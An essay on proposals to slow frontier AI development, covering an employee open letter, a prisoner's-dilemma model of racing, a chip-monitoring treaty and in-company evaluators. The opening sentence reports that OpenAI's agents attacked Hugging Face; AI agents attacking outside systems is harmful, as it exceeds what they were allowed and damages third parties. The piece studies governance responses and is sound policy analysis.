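On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the employees wanted tools for slowing AI if that became necessary. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Willison (2026), including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported the request and would have gone somewhat further.

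The signatories fear that competition will keep companies from slowing down as AI takes over more of its own development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who usually advocates speed, said after the attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

A prisoner's dilemma is easier to escape if the same players meet repeatedly and can detect cheating. Suppose two companies each earn 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. A company that races alone earns 5 for one year, after which its rival races too. If *d* is the chance that the contest continues for another year, holding back pays when

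3 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), which means *d* ≥ ½.

Monitoring helps because a company that detects cheating sooner can respond sooner, which reduces the gain from cheating. This fails if a one-year lead is enough to win for good, because the rival never gets to respond. MacAskill thinks the United States and China would be in the repeated version, because each would find it very hard to hide an acceleration from the other's spies. But he concedes that very fast progress would give each a strong reason to cheat before the other noticed.

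The strongest reason to prepare early is that the tools take time to build. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop secure controls inside AI chips. Until then, a government that wanted to limit training would have to use inspectors or switch chips off entirely. Neither would help leaders much if they had only a few months.

Some preparations are safer than others. A method for counting chips or a trial inspection gives officials little power over anybody. A remote off switch gives its holder power over every hospital and university whose computers contain it. If nothing checked that power, Pettit would say that the holder dominated them even without ever pressing the switch. Scher and colleagues mention the option of letting the United States and China each shut down the other's monitored clusters. That would make the two governments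 more careful with each other, but it would not protect a university in either country. A switch that also needed an order from a local court would protect it better.

Amodei went further than the July statement in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's report on the reaction, he called for external evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

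Evaluators inside a company could find problems before an accident and check whether engineers had fixed them. METR and Redwood Research had not checked OpenAI's repairs. Using such evaluators would require no agreement about the long-term future and would restrict nobody outside the company. But a company that invites evaluators in can also remove them, much as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A law that guaranteed evaluators access and let them report to a regulator would make their presence less dependent on the company's goodwill.

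Coordinating on pace is riskier. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies would probably need permission from governments. Leading companies could also use a shared limit on pace to keep newcomers from catching up. An agreement would be harder to abuse if it covered only dangerous training, lasted a year at a time and let new companies join on equal terms.

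### Testing the 16-chip limit

Monitoring clusters more powerful than 16 H100s is one of the lighter controls in Scher and colleagues' treaty, so it is a fair test of the five premises.

Preventing extinction is important enough to justify some sacrifice. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent instead of 10 could still support the chip limit, because few people own enough chips to be affected. It is harder to show that survival depends on the limit. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, while 1,000 would take 12 days. With a ceiling of 10²⁷, the figure Aguirre prefers, 1,000 chips would need 32 years, and governments could leave them unrestricted. People who reject the treaty's low ceiling therefore have little reason to accept such a low chip limit.

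A milder rule might also be enough. Owners of small clusters could register them and report sales without moving them to a monitored site. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors can't verify what today's chips are doing without physical access to them. They expect that secure controls inside chips could eventually remove the need to gather the chips in one place, so that requirement could have its own exit condition.

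The limit would probably stop a company, but a government determined to hide chips might get around it. Most AI chips are in relatively few large data centres, which inspectors could begin monitoring almost immediately. Smaller clusters could take longer to find. The draft gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, but Scher and colleagues' own timetable allows two years for those with 16 to 100 chips. They also think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If someone could link 100 hidden clusters of 16 chips without losing efficiency, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week.

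The chip limit's direct burden is modest, because owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. The limit alone doesn't forbid anyone to speak or publish. Searches of private premises would be more intrusive, and a court should have to approve them. But better algorithms would weaken the limit every year, which is why Scher and colleagues pair it with a ban on research. Anyone defending the limit must also justify silencing computer scientists, unless the limit can be adopted without the ban. In that case, governments could adopt it for a few years and accept that it would gradually lose its effect.

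The draft is weakest on the premise about power. The technical body could lower the limit, subject to a veto by either founding government, and the limit would last indefinitely unless the council agreed to lift it. Most of these rules could change without making the limit less effective at first. The treaty could make the limit expire every three years unless a majority of members renewed it, and forbid the council to set it below eight H100s without the approval of national legislatures. It could also let owners appeal to their own courts. If members failed to renew the limit, owners of small clusters would still have to register them, but the inspectors would have to leave.
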